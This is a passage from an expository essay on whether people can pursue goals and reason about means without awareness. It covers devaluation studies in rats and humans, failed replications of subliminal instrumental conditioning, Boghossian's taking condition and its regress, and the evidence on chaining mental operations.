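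A rat may therefore need to taste the sugar again to find out that it no longer likes it. Until then, it may keep working for the sugar in a goal-directed way. Balleine and colleagues attribute the immediate drop in the second action to a simpler learned reaction to signals of food, which doesn't require the animal to know what its action achieves. Experimenters must exclude that reaction before they can treat a drop after devaluation as good evidence of a goal. They also need to know that the animal has learned of the result's lost value before they can treat persistence as good evidence of habit.

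### Two ways of valuing an action

Simple formulas capture the difference between the two kinds of control. A goal-directed agent works out the value of an action, V(a), from its possible results:

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o)

To evaluate an action a, the agent multiplies the probability that each result o follows a by o's current value, u(o), and adds up the products. The probabilities serve as means-end beliefs and the values as desires. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, likewise distinguish belief-like representations of what is most probable from desire-like representations of what is most valuable.

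A habitual agent stores a single number for each action, Q(a), and corrects it after every try:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward just received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference between r and Q(a) is the prediction error. If r is higher than Q(a), Q(a) goes up a little, and if r is lower, Q(a) goes down. Q(a) does not record what the reward was.

Suppose food worth 10 follows half of a rat's presses, and nothing follows the rest. V is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. After long training, Q fluctuates around 5 with each press, so we can treat it as exactly 5. If the food then becomes worthless, u(food) drops to 0, and V falls to 0 before the rat touches the lever again. Q is still 5, because only another press can change it. With α = 0.1, one unrewarded press brings Q to 5 + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = 4.5, a second to 4.05, and seven to just under 2.4.

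By these formulas, the control rats' Q values would have fallen in the same way, because pressing the lever brought them no food either. If habit alone had controlled the pressing, the groups would not have differed, but Adams and Dickinson found that they did. Shea (2008) calls immediate and high sensitivity to devaluation the signature of the goal-directed system, whereas a habit changes only after considerable experience of going unrewarded. The belief criterion works similarly. If a goal-directed rat learned that the lever was disconnected, P(food | press) would become 0 and V would fall at once, even though the rat valued the food as much as before.

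Neither formula has a term for awareness, and a habitual action can be conscious. For example, a woman who has moved house may turn into her old street out of habit while fully aware that she is doing it. The devaluation test was not designed to answer the separate question of whether anyone can compute V without awareness.

### When people keep pressing

In rats, long training tends to turn goal-directed actions into habits. Experimenters have struggled to show the same in people. Tricomi and colleagues trained participants to press keys for two foods, then had them eat one of the foods until it no longer appealed. After one day of training, people pressed less for that food, but after three days they kept pressing. Three later studies failed to find this effect of training.

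In two of those studies, most participants kept pressing even after the short training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it right away, so some might have been saving it for later. Others might have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the session. If so, u(food) never reached 0, and their pressing was goal-directed rather than habitual.

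They tested this with money, which people do not get full of. One outcome first earned money and later cost money, while the other kept its value. The analysis covered 107 students, 55 of whom trained for one day and 52 for three. As the team had predicted, training length made no difference, and most participants responded to the change in value. The devaluation tended to have worked less well for those who kept pressing, and some of them had misunderstood the instructions. In a reanalysis of data from the two earlier studies, which was not preregistered, the team found that habit-like pressing also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. The team had preregistered a prediction that all the participants would form a single goal-directed group, but a model with two groups fitted better.

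People form habits, but they can often override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which participants gave habitual responses when forced to answer fast, and goal-directed ones when they had longer to prepare. Training outside the laboratory may also help bring out habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) describes a phone game in which people could dig for gold, worth real money, at any hour. On the third or the tenth day, a message announced that the warehouse was full, so any more gold that day would be worthless, and each visit still had a small cost. Visits fell by about 88% after short training and by 72% to 77% after long training, by the model's estimates. Long training made people less sensitive to the change, but they still gave up most of their visits. An index of each participant's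 own adjustment showed no difference between short and long training.

The faulty tests are a reason to be careful when using persistence to assess the shared-form claim. If a person keeps performing an action, this shows that the action no longer depends on its goal only if the person has stopped wanting the result. An experimenter can ask participants whether they still want a snack, but she cannot use the same method to check a goal they are unaware of.

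### Learning from hidden cues

In the studies described so far, participants could see everything that mattered. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues asked whether people can learn what to do from cues they cannot see. Instrumental conditioning is learning through the consequences of one's own actions. In each round, an abstract symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two masking images. Participants then chose between a safe response, which won nothing, and a risky one. Depending on the symbol, the risky response won £1, lost £1 or made no difference. The experimenters told participants that the outcome depended on a hidden cue and encouraged them to follow their intuition.

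Twenty people played three sessions of 120 rounds in a brain scanner, with three new symbols in each session. Choosing at random would have earned nothing on average, but the players won £7.50. By the end, about 63% of their responses were correct. When the experimenters finally showed them the symbols, they preferred the ones that had paid, although none recognised any symbol from the game. In a separate test of whether two masked symbols were the same or different, they were right 48% of the time.

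Pessiglione and colleagues modelled the choices with the Q formula, keeping a value for each hidden symbol. The model's values and prediction errors matched activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in reward. As they point out, this kind of learning does not require any representation of how the task works. They did not test whether choices would change if the money became worthless halfway through, and a learner using only the Q formula would have passed the test they did run. Even taken at face value, then, the experiment is evidence of habit-like learning from unseen cues, but it provides little evidence about non-conscious means-end beliefs.

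In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) also reported that participants learned from unseen cues, but only when they attended to the place where the cue appeared.

### Weak awareness that looks like none

Pessiglione and colleagues scanned 22 people but dropped two who could describe parts of the symbols, scored above chance in the same-or-different test and won unusually large amounts. The other 20 counted as unaware because none of their scores differed significantly from chance. Sorting people this way can introduce a selection error, because test scores reflect luck as well as ability.

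Suppose every participant in an experiment can tell two cues apart 55% of the time, and the awareness test has 40 trials. They will average 22 correct answers, but nearly a third of them will get 20 or fewer by bad luck. If the experimenter keeps only that third, the group will have scored no better than chance, but its members can still tell the cues apart 55% of the time. Their average would rise to 55% on a second test, an effect called regression to the mean. Anything they learned in the main task might therefore have come from cues they could dimly see.

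Similarly, a person whose score is not significantly above chance may still be weakly aware. In the 120-trial test that Pessiglione and colleagues used, a person could get 70 right, or 58%, without differing significantly from chance. The group averaged 48%, so it is unlikely that many of them had much ability. But scores on the test correlated at 0.26 with winnings, and among 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant, so a modest link between weak awareness and winnings could easily have gone undetected.

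Checking awareness at the end of a task adds to the problem because participants can forget what they noticed. In the surveillance task, participants watch paired stimuli while busy with something else, and researchers infer unaware learning from those who later fail to report the pairings. But some of them may have noticed the pairings and forgotten them. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) re-examined the findings of a large replication of that task.

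### The attempts to repeat it

The psychologist Lina Skora and her colleagues have tested learning from hidden cues several times. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first used masked cues and money, as in the 2008 design, but with changes to make it more sensitive. The second used continuous flash suppression, in which a flashing pattern shown to one eye keeps the other eye's image out of awareness. This let the cue, the action and the outcome overlap in time. The reward was something pleasant in itself instead of money. Participants did not learn to approach the good cues and avoid the bad ones in either experiment.

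The team also carried out a registered replication, for which a journal reviews the plan before the results are in. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020) set out to follow the original design and add Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. FORRT's catalogue entry, named after the original paper, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the replication as failed, with evidence that no unconscious learning took place.

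People may learn something that doesn't show in their choices. The heart slows more after a mistake than after a success, and this difference can appear before people can say which choice is right. To look for such learning, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, recorded heartbeats during 120 rounds with masked cues. After each round, participants judged whether the cue was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. The researchers counted participants as aware of the cue if they answered correctly with any confidence. Among the 27 people in the analysis of unaware rounds, the heart responded the same way to wins and losses, and choices showed no learning. In the aware rounds, the heart slowed after losses as usual.

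The 2024 experiment bears more directly on means-end reasoning because it tested learning a link separately from using it. Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, recruited 38 people and analysed 25. In one condition, participants spent 70 rounds learning which visible symbols to approach and which to avoid, then 70 rounds responding to the same symbols behind masks. In the other, the symbols were masked throughout. With visible symbols, d′ was 2.90, equivalent to about 93% correct for someone with no bias towards either response. With masked symbols, it was 0.03, close to chance. More surprisingly, people who had learned the right response to a visible symbol could not produce it once the symbol was masked.

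Selection error can't explain these null results, since hidden awareness would make people look better at learning. A more serious worry is that the researchers may have thrown out the rounds in which non-conscious perception was also at its best, because they discarded 17% of the masked rounds as aware and excluded 12 participants who were aware too often. Their statistics favoured no learning over any expected effect down to a d′ of 0.32, well below the 0.7 they had estimated from the 2008 experiment, but a smaller effect could still exist.

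In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) found no sign of habit when people could not consciously see the symbols they were responding to, although psychologists have long assumed that habits run without awareness. They recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75. Over 400 rounds, participants learned to take or pass on four symbols that stood for two brands of ice cream, only one of which earned points in any given block. The experimenters then changed which symbols were worth taking, so that the old response was still right for half of them and wrong for the other half. When participants could see the symbols, they did better where the old response was still right, which is a sign of habit. When the symbols were masked, they performed at chance and did not lean towards the old response.

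Höhmann and colleagues conclude that even a well-established habit may need a consciously perceived cue. Alternatively, masking may leave too little information about the symbol for any process to use, conscious or not. Skora and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn simple associations between masked stimuli, so some information gets through in some experiments. But telling two symbols apart well enough to pick a response may require more information. Skora is an author of all five of these negative studies, although an earlier experiment by a different team also found no learning without awareness. On balance, the 2008 result does not look reliable.

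### Hidden cues and hidden goals

Participants in all of these masking experiments knew their options and knew that they wanted to win. They also saw the result of each choice, except in the ice-cream experiment, which gave feedback only during training. The masks hid only the cue indicating which option would win. If the negative results are right, people cannot use an unseen symbol as a premise about what to do. This does not apply to the lecturer, who could see the window and feel the stale air. He was unaware of his goal, of the step from goal to action, or of the action itself, none of which these experiments hid.

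A closer test would leave the cues visible and make the rule hard to notice. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara and colleagues had people draw cards from four decks, two of which lost money in the long run. They reported that participants began to favour the better decks before they could explain why. Later researchers questioned people more closely, after every draw, and found that good choices went along with knowing which decks were good.

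The value of a result may be easier to pick up without awareness than the link between action and result. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a review about pain in fish, describes people who squeezed a handgrip harder when a subliminal picture showed a larger sum of money at stake. Former opioid addicts pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they could not feel them. People in these experiments had been told what to do, and it remains unknown whether they could have learned it from rewards they did not notice.

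## Moving from a goal to an action without deliberating

The lecturer wants fresher air and knows that opening the window would let some in, but something still has to take him from wanting and knowing to crossing the room. People can move from a goal to an action by deliberating, but they cannot always do it that way, because deliberating is itself something people do for reasons, so each deliberation would require another before it.

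### The regress argument

People must be able to act for a reason without deliberating first, because otherwise they could never begin to deliberate for a reason. A woman choosing between two flats sits down to compare them because the choice matters and she has to answer by Friday. If acting for a reason always required prior deliberation, she would first have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate. She would have done that for a reason too, so she would have had to deliberate about it beforehand, and so on without end, and she could never start comparing the flats.

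Matthews (2005), in *Unconscious Reasons*, credits this argument to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle and illustrates it with a tennis player. She has reasons for her strokes, but if she had to think them through, the game would never start. Even afterwards, she may be unable to say why she moved her racket one way rather than another. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder developed the argument in 2012. They conclude that people must be able to think and act for reasons through processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary, and that deliberation depends on these processes.

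A critic could deny that people always deliberate for a reason, since the question of what to do often just comes to mind. Every action done for a reason might then follow some deliberation that nobody had a reason to start, and the regress would stop. But once the woman is comparing the flats, she moves from "the second one is damp" to "that counts against it" without first deliberating about whether to make that move, so at some point she responds to a reason without deliberating.

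A similar regress threatens a milder requirement, that people must recognise their reasons as reasons. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard imagines a man conditioned so that, when he is thirsty, he puts a coin in anything he takes for a pencil sharpener. A desire and a belief cause his action, but he isn't being rational. Korsgaard argues that conditioning him to do something sensible instead wouldn't make him any more rational, because he has to be moved by his own recognition that the desire and the belief support the action. Peter Railton replied in 2004 that conditioning could produce this recognition too. If the lecturer's desire for air and his belief about the window can merely happen to him, so can the thought that they give him a reason, and so can any further recognition needed to confirm that thought.

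Korsgaard answers that some principles, such as taking the means to one's ends, are part of what it is to act, so anyone who acts already follows them. But if people can take the means to their ends without first recognising a reason to, it is hard to see why they couldn't act on an ordinary reason in the same way.

These arguments prove that some responses to reasons come without prior deliberation, but not that the lecturer's response was one of them. They also do not prove that people are unaware of such responses, since the tennis player knows that she is hitting the ball. Nor do they support the idea that a hidden deliberation takes place whenever a conscious one does not. If hidden deliberation were another thing the person did for reasons, the regress would start again. If it is a process that merely occurs in her, it is one possible explanation of undeliberated action and needs its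 own evidence.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson explained intentional action without requiring deliberation. In *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action*, Schlosser presents Davidson's example of a cook who adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, and supposes that the cook does so out of habit while thinking about something else. For Davidson, the action is intentional because the cook's desire and belief cause it and make sense of it. The cook needs attitudes from which he "could have reasoned that his action was desirable", but he need not have done any reasoning.

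### Emily's dissatisfaction

In other cases a person does deliberate, and her conscious judgement goes against her reasons. *acting rationally* (2019) summarises Arpaly's example of Emily, a chemistry PhD student. Emily has become dissatisfied and lost her motivation, but her best judgement is that she should carry on. In fact, her dissatisfaction comes from good reasons for quitting, such as that her talents may lie elsewhere.

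Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, and they usually regard it as irrational. But Arpaly argues that Emily could be more rational to leave than to stay. In a passage from her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she writes that a person would sometimes be "significantly irrational" to follow her best judgement and only trivially irrational to act against it.

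Whether quitting would be rational depends on what caused Emily's dissatisfaction. If she has lost heart because of a wet spring, and chemistry also happens to be wrong for her, quitting would be lucky but not rational. If she is responding to the reasons for quitting, her mood should lift when she gets a project that suits her and sink when it ends. A student could sincerely believe that she ought to stay. Many real students may believe this only half-heartedly and partly see the case against it, but that isn't part of the example.

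Emily knows that she is unhappy but not what her unhappiness is a response to. The case also leaves open whether she has inferred anything, even unconsciously. Two years of failed experiments could have made the laboratory unpleasant to her, as one bad meal can put a person off a restaurant. Her wish to leave would then reflect a good reason even though she had never moved from premises to a conclusion. The stronger version of the shared-form claim, which concerns the kind of process, requires such a move, so it needs an account of what makes a mental step an inference.

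### The taking condition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and he concludes that they are wet. His first two beliefs cause the third, but causation is not enough for inference. A habitual depressive may find that whenever he thinks he is having fun, he then thinks of how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but according to Boghossian he hasn't inferred the second, because he doesn't regard the first as support for it. Boghossian therefore proposes the taking condition: a person who infers takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws the conclusion for that reason.

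The 2012 paper sets practical reasoning aside, but the condition extends naturally to it. Boghossian's *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) gives the example of someone who intends to go to Paris, believes that if he goes he will buy a ticket, and so forms the intention to buy one. Under the condition, the lecturer would have to take his goal and the facts about the window to support opening it. Schlosser, in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, defends a similar requirement for acting on reasons in general. By contrast, *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* explores the view that a person can respond to the force of a reason without judging or taking it to be a reason.

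Taking seems to require awareness because of the role Boghossian wants inference to play. As he remarks, we blame people for reasoning badly but not for digesting badly. In *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* (2019) he argues that this makes sense only if inferring is something a person does, not just something that happens in her. In the kind of reasoning he has in mind, the thinker is aware, or can become aware, of why she is moving from some beliefs to others. If a conclusion just came to her and felt right, she would have to go back and check how she had reached it to be fully rational. The lecturer might qualify if he could say what he was doing when asked, but Emily would not.

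The taking condition leads to a regress too, which Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose taking is the belief that if it rained, and if rain means wet streets, then the streets are wet. If the man needs this belief as an extra premise, he has three premises, and he has to take all three to support the conclusion. He then needs a fourth premise, then a fifth, and so on.

Boghossian considers whether the man could follow a rule instead. His example is a person whose policy is to answer every email at once. To follow this rule, she has to grasp what it requires, notice that an email has arrived and conclude that she must answer it now, which is itself an inference. If every inference involves following a rule, and following a rule always involves an inference, nobody can infer anything.

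By 2018 Boghossian had come to think that these regresses could be stopped. A thinker can reach the taking state without an earlier inference, by intuition, through a vivid impression that if premises like these are true, a conclusion like this must be too. That state can then guide her without a further inference, just as a player's general intention to hit balls on the left with a backhand can guide his strokes. When people make quick, effortless inferences and don't notice any taking, Boghossian says that the taking is tacit, in the way that a phone's owner still follows the rules for unlocking it long after she has stopped thinking about them.

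This reply weakens the case for requiring awareness. If taking can guide someone who doesn't notice it, a distracted lecturer can satisfy the condition, as long as he could recover his grounds if he tried. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, rejects even that requirement. She argues that many mental transitions have the hallmarks of inference even though the person is not aware of what she is responding to and why, and could not become aware of it by reflection.

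Boghossian discusses Mark Richard's example of a man who has often seen two acquaintances at conventions. One day it occurs to him that they are sleeping together, but he can't say what led him to think so. Richard suspects that at least some cases like this are inferences. Boghossian prefers to call the man's thought a sudden intuition with a causal history. The man's own report can't settle which description is right, because he noticed the same things on either one. Progress requires a way to identify an inference by how it behaves.

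### A rule that nobody represents

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum drop the taking condition for the basic case and define a "bare inferential transition" by how the mind moves from one state to another. The states must have parts in a definite arrangement, as a sentence has words. A picture of a banana has no such parts, because any piece cut from it still shows a bit of the scene. A logical rule built into the mind must lead from one state to the next because of how the parts are arranged, with nothing else intervening to cause the transition.

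The standard example of such a rule is modus ponens, which leads from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q", whatever p and q are about. A rule is built in, in this sense, if a mind in the first kind of state always goes on to the second, barring breakdowns such as a memory failure or a blow to the head. Neither the person nor any part of her needs to represent the rule, just as a spring can shut a door without containing an instruction to do so. This avoids Carroll's regress, because the rule never becomes another premise.

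Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also accept a form of taking. They imagine a logician who has convinced herself that modus ponens is invalid. Her mind still makes inferences of that form, but she would not endorse them, whereas most people would be disposed to think "the apple is red, therefore it is coloured". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a step that the person is disposed to endorse a rich inferential transition, and they think even this need not be conscious.

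The disagreement with Boghossian is partly about what inference is for. He doesn't mind if psychologists use the word for automatic processes, as long as they remember that we can't hold people responsible for them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't address when a conclusion is justified. If the shared-form claim is about the kind of process, their account is more useful, but it won't satisfy those who think practical reason includes being answerable for one's reasoning.

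### Telling inference from association

An association links two thoughts because they have occurred together, whether or not they are logically related. One way to distinguish association from inference is to change a sentence's logical form while keeping most of its words. Someone who infers from "this is poison" that she shouldn't drink it will not draw the same conclusion from "this is not poison". If the word "poison" only triggers a feeling of danger, adding "not" should make little difference.

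Another way to tell an inference from an association is to see what it takes to break it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who learns that bananas are really red and that every yellow one she has seen was part of an elaborate prank. As soon as she believes this, she will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. But an association between bananas and yellow would fade only as she came across bananas without yellow and yellow without bananas. Goal-directed and habitual lever pressing in rats differ in a similar way when a food becomes worthless.

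The two philosophers also describe a reader so absorbed in Descartes that she doesn't consciously register the front door opening and closing. A moment later she finds herself believing her roommate is home. Her landlord comes in more often than her roommate does, so association alone should have made her think of him, but she knows he is out of the country. She plausibly used this knowledge without noticing, though the case is imaginary.

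The experimental evidence cited is a 2012 study by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p, then q" for 2.5 seconds, then "p" for 50 milliseconds between two masks. The hidden "p" made "q" easier to process. A hidden "q" did not make "p" easier to process, although an association formed by seeing the two together in the sentence should work in both directions.

This is suggestive, but people read "p" before "q" and often recall learned sequences, such as the alphabet, more easily forwards than backwards, which could also explain the result. Rewording the sentence as "q if p" would help to separate the two explanations. The participants also read the conditional consciously, so at most one premise and the inference itself were hidden. The result is also hard to reconcile with the experiments of Skora and colleagues, in which people who had learned how to respond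 to a visible symbol could not do so once it was masked.

People seem to make simple deductions without being asked to. In a 2011 study by Handley and colleagues, participants read short arguments and judged either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. Sometimes logic and believability conflicted, as when a valid argument concluded that a feather is heavy. The conflict made judgements of believability slower and less accurate but hardly affected judgements of logic. But the participants could see all the premises, so this is evidence that the deduction is automatic, not that it can occur without awareness.

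Research on initiations, which began with Aronson and Mills in 1959, comes closer to supporting the shared-form claim. Students who go through a harsh and degrading initiation to join a fraternity tend to like it more than students who join a similar one without an initiation. Associating the fraternity with the initiation should have made them like it less. On the usual explanation, they believe that only a stupid person would suffer so much for a mediocre group and that they are not stupid, so they conclude that the group is excellent. If so, the effect should disappear in people who lack the second belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that it does disappear when people think they are stupid or have lowered self-esteem. Changing one premise changes the result, although the result is an opinion and not an action.

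Lumer thinks non-conscious processes are less capable. He describes them as modular (each works on its own limited information) and associative (they follow links of meaning without taking syntax into account). He therefore thinks they handle the steps of a decision correctly only in simple cases.

Experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues show people responding to a word and neglecting the syntax around it. *Negatives Are Hard To Understand* (2010) describes a version in which participants watched someone pour sugar into two glasses of water, which were then labeled "sucrose" and "poison". People were averse to drinking from the glass labeled "poison" even though they had seen what went into it. *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives* reports some reluctance to choose or consume food even when it was labeled "not poison" or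 "not sodium cyanide" (a deadly poison).

The "not cyanide" label on the sugar was true and, if anything, should have been reassuring. The simplest explanation is that the word "cyanide" put people off by association and "not" failed to cancel the effect. Another possibility is that the label made people suspicious, because nobody normally labels sugar "not cyanide". *Negatives Are Hard To Understand* mentions a drinking fountain with a sign saying that its water was safe, which prompted a colleague to ask about the water. That reaction was a reasonable inference, and it depended on understanding the sign. But people who have just watched the sugar go into the glass have little reason to be suspicious, so association better explains their hesitation. They could presumably also read the label and say what it meant. The same label can therefore support a correct inference and trigger an association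 that conflicts with it. In other cases, a person's hesitation alone doesn't show whether inference or association caused it.

### From premises to movement

Modus ponens ends in a belief, but the lecturer's reasoning has to end in an action, opening a window. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum note that the practical syllogism differs from their built-in rules because a competing desire can block it. If the lecturer remembers that the microphone will pick up the traffic, he may leave the window shut. A desire does not block a built-in rule in this way. A man who believes that it rained, and that rain means wet streets, will conclude that the streets are wet even if he wants them to be dry.

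So the practical syllogism is not a built-in rule as they define it, and their account of inference does not by itself explain how an end and a means-end belief produce an action. Dividing the step in two might fix this. A built-in rule might lead from the end and the belief to a state that favours opening the window, and another process might then determine whether the person opens it. A competing desire could stop the second stage without stopping the first.

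Schlosser argues that automatic behaviour can be flexible enough to count as the pursuit of a goal. For example, people who have read words about helping adapt their help to the situation and to their beliefs about it, which a fixed response to a cue could not do. The argument is sound if the behaviour occurs, but his examples come from research on priming, whose best-known results have often failed to replicate. He acknowledges this but thinks some of the effects are probably real.

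### Stich's isolated states

Inference also needs suitable states to work with. In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that some of the states that help produce our beliefs are not beliefs themselves. He called them subdoxastic, from the Greek word for opinion. English speakers, for instance, have mental states that reflect the rules of English grammar and let them hear that a sentence is badly formed. Most cannot state the rules, and Stich pointed out that this information also combines with very little else they think.

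Suppose a woman believes that if English has a certain rule, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If she also believes that English has the rule, she can conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if her language system merely uses the rule to process sentences, she won't draw that conclusion, however much she cares about the question. An ordinary belief can combine with almost any other belief. The lecturer's belief that the window opens could lead him to let in some air, or to worry about burglars when he locks up.

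Stich treated both lack of access to consciousness and isolation from other beliefs as marks of subdoxastic states. Isolation is the more useful mark for the shared-form claim. If beliefs had to be accessible to consciousness by definition, no state that a person was unable to bring to mind could count as a means-end belief, whatever experiments showed. Researchers can test for isolation by giving people a new fact that matters only in combination with the state in question and seeing whether they act differently. Isolation also comes in degrees, so some cases will be borderline.

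Some part of Emily has registered that her talents lie elsewhere. This information affects her mood but does not seem to combine with her beliefs about careers. If it did, she would probably change her mind about the PhD. In that respect it resembles the grammarian's rule more than an ordinary belief. The lecturer's knowledge of windows, by contrast, is available for any purpose, and he could tell anyone who asked what opening one does. If he inferred what to do, he did so from ordinary beliefs that he wasn't attending to at the time.

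## Comparing options and chaining several steps

Opening the window took the lecturer one step. Suppose instead that the window is locked and the key is in a cupboard at the back of the hall. To get fresh air he has to open the window, to open the window he needs the key, and to get the key he has to walk away from the window. Or suppose he could also open the door, turn down the radiator or end the lecture early. People can handle both complications by deliberating. The boldest version of the shared-form claim is that people can also handle them without awareness.

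### Working backwards from a goal

In 1972 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published an analysis of how people solve problems with several steps. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, explains its central method, means-ends analysis. The solver looks for the biggest difference between the present state and the goal, and chooses an operation that would reduce it. If something blocks that operation, the solver makes removing the obstacle a subgoal and tackles it the same way.

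Newell and Simon's everyday example is a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which his car would reduce, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the staff don't know he needs one, so he looks for a telephone. Like Aristotle's man who needs a coat, he works back from his goal until he reaches something he can do at once.

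The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists often use, shows the method more exactly. A small, a medium and a large disk are stacked in order of size on the leftmost of three pegs, with the large disk at the bottom. The solver has to move all three to the rightmost peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

1. The biggest difference is that the large disk is on the wrong peg. The solver wants to move it to the right, but the medium disk is on top of it. The medium disk should go to the middle, but the small disk is on top of that. Nothing is on top of the small disk, so the solver moves it to the right peg.
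2. The medium disk is now free, and the solver moves it to the middle peg.
3. The large disk still can't go to the right peg, because the small disk is there. The solver moves the small disk to the middle, on top of the medium one.
4. The large disk goes to the right peg.
5. The medium disk is now the largest one out of place, and the small disk is on top of it. The solver moves the small disk to the left peg.
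6. The medium disk goes to the right peg.
7. The small disk follows it.

Before the first move, the solver has three unfinished goals, one for each disk, and has to return to them in the right order. People find this hard. Anderson reports that the time they take to make a move in this puzzle correlates strongly with the number of subgoals they have to set first.

Newell and Simon based their analysis on computer programs that simulated human thought. The procedure refers to states, differences and operations, and a machine can carry it out without being aware of anything. Chained means-end reasoning therefore doesn't require awareness in principle, but it does require somewhere to store subgoals and intermediate results. Whether the human brain has such a store outside awareness is an empirical question.

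A long series of actions does not prove that someone has used such a store. Lumer mentions rare cases of sleepwalkers driving long distances and writing short, garbled emails. He attributes most of this to automatic responses, in which each new situation triggers the next movement, although he thinks sleepwalkers also make some primitive decisions. Someone could also get through several steps by always doing whatever brings the situation closer to the goal. Anderson calls this method hill climbing, and it requires no subgoals.

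Detours are more revealing. The puzzle's third move takes the small disk off the peg where it has to end up, which looks like a step backwards to anyone who isn't keeping the large disk in mind. People are reluctant to make such moves. If the lecturer turned away from the locked window, fetched the key and came back without noticing any of it, this would be much better evidence of non-conscious chaining than the sleepwalker's drive, provided he had never fetched that key before.

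### Passing a result from one step to the next

Global workspace theory gives a reason to expect that people can't compare options or chain several steps without awareness. *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (Tal and Mudrik, 2024) summarises the version that the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed. In this version, the workspace is a network of brain cells whose long connections link specialised processes that otherwise work separately. A person is conscious of whatever information is in the network at the time. Other information can affect the process that handles it, but cannot direct behaviour more widely.

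A single operation seems to work without the workspace. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* describes experiments in which participants judge whether a visible digit is larger or smaller than 5. A hidden digit comes just before it. Many laboratories have found that people respond faster when both digits fall on the same side of 5. On Dehaene's interpretation, participants consciously prepare the comparison when they hear the instructions, then apply it to the hidden digit without awareness.

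*The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (Sackur and Dehaene, 2009) tested what happens when a second operation needs the result of the first. Participants had to add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, then compare the result with 5. Given a 4 and told to add, they should get 6 and answer "larger". When the digits were visible, people could do this, though imperfectly. The comparison started before the addition had finished and at first used the original digit, so a 4 initially biased them towards "smaller". When the digits were hidden, people could still do the addition or the comparison alone, but not one after the other.

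The result fits the theory, since the addition process has to make its 6 available to the comparison process. But *How Awareness Changes the Relative Weights of Evidence During Human Decision-Making* suggests another explanation. A hidden digit may provide so little evidence that the first step never reaches a definite result. The brain could then use the same chain of processes for hidden and visible digits, with the hidden ones too weak to get past the first step.

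A simple calculation shows how much a weak signal could matter. Suppose each of two steps has two possible outcomes and comes out right 60% of the time, independently of the other. If the second step uses the result of the first, the final answer is right when both steps are right or when two errors cancel out:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

An experimenter would need roughly 200 trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing, but about 4,900 trials for 52%. Even if the two steps were connected, someone running an experiment of ordinary size would conclude that the chain had failed.

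Chaining steps is demanding even when the stimuli are visible. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had participants do two quick tasks in a row, which were either independent or linked, so that the second depended on the first. Linking the tasks slowed people down more than doing two tasks normally does. Since chaining is slow and effortful for people who see the digits clearly, it is likely to be much less reliable when the digits are faint.

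Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, argues without relying on hidden stimuli that calculations with several steps need consciousness. To work out 364 × 279 mentally, a person has to remember 3,276, 25,480 and 72,800 long enough to add them. On what Gilhooly calls the standard view in cognitive science, these numbers must be highly activated in working memory, the short-term store for material in use, and highly activated contents are conscious. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1910 that unconscious work never delivered the finished result of a long calculation.

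Gilhooly's conclusion is plausible for large multiplications. But a defender of non-conscious chaining would dispute the step from "highly activated" to "conscious", and Poincaré was describing his own experience. The definition of awareness also matters. If being aware of a result means being able to use it freely in thought, then anyone who can pass a result to whatever process needs it is aware of it by definition. However, the lecturer might have a fixed connection between two processes, which could pass on a result that he couldn't report or use for anything else. This would allow some chaining without awareness, but only between processes that were already connected.

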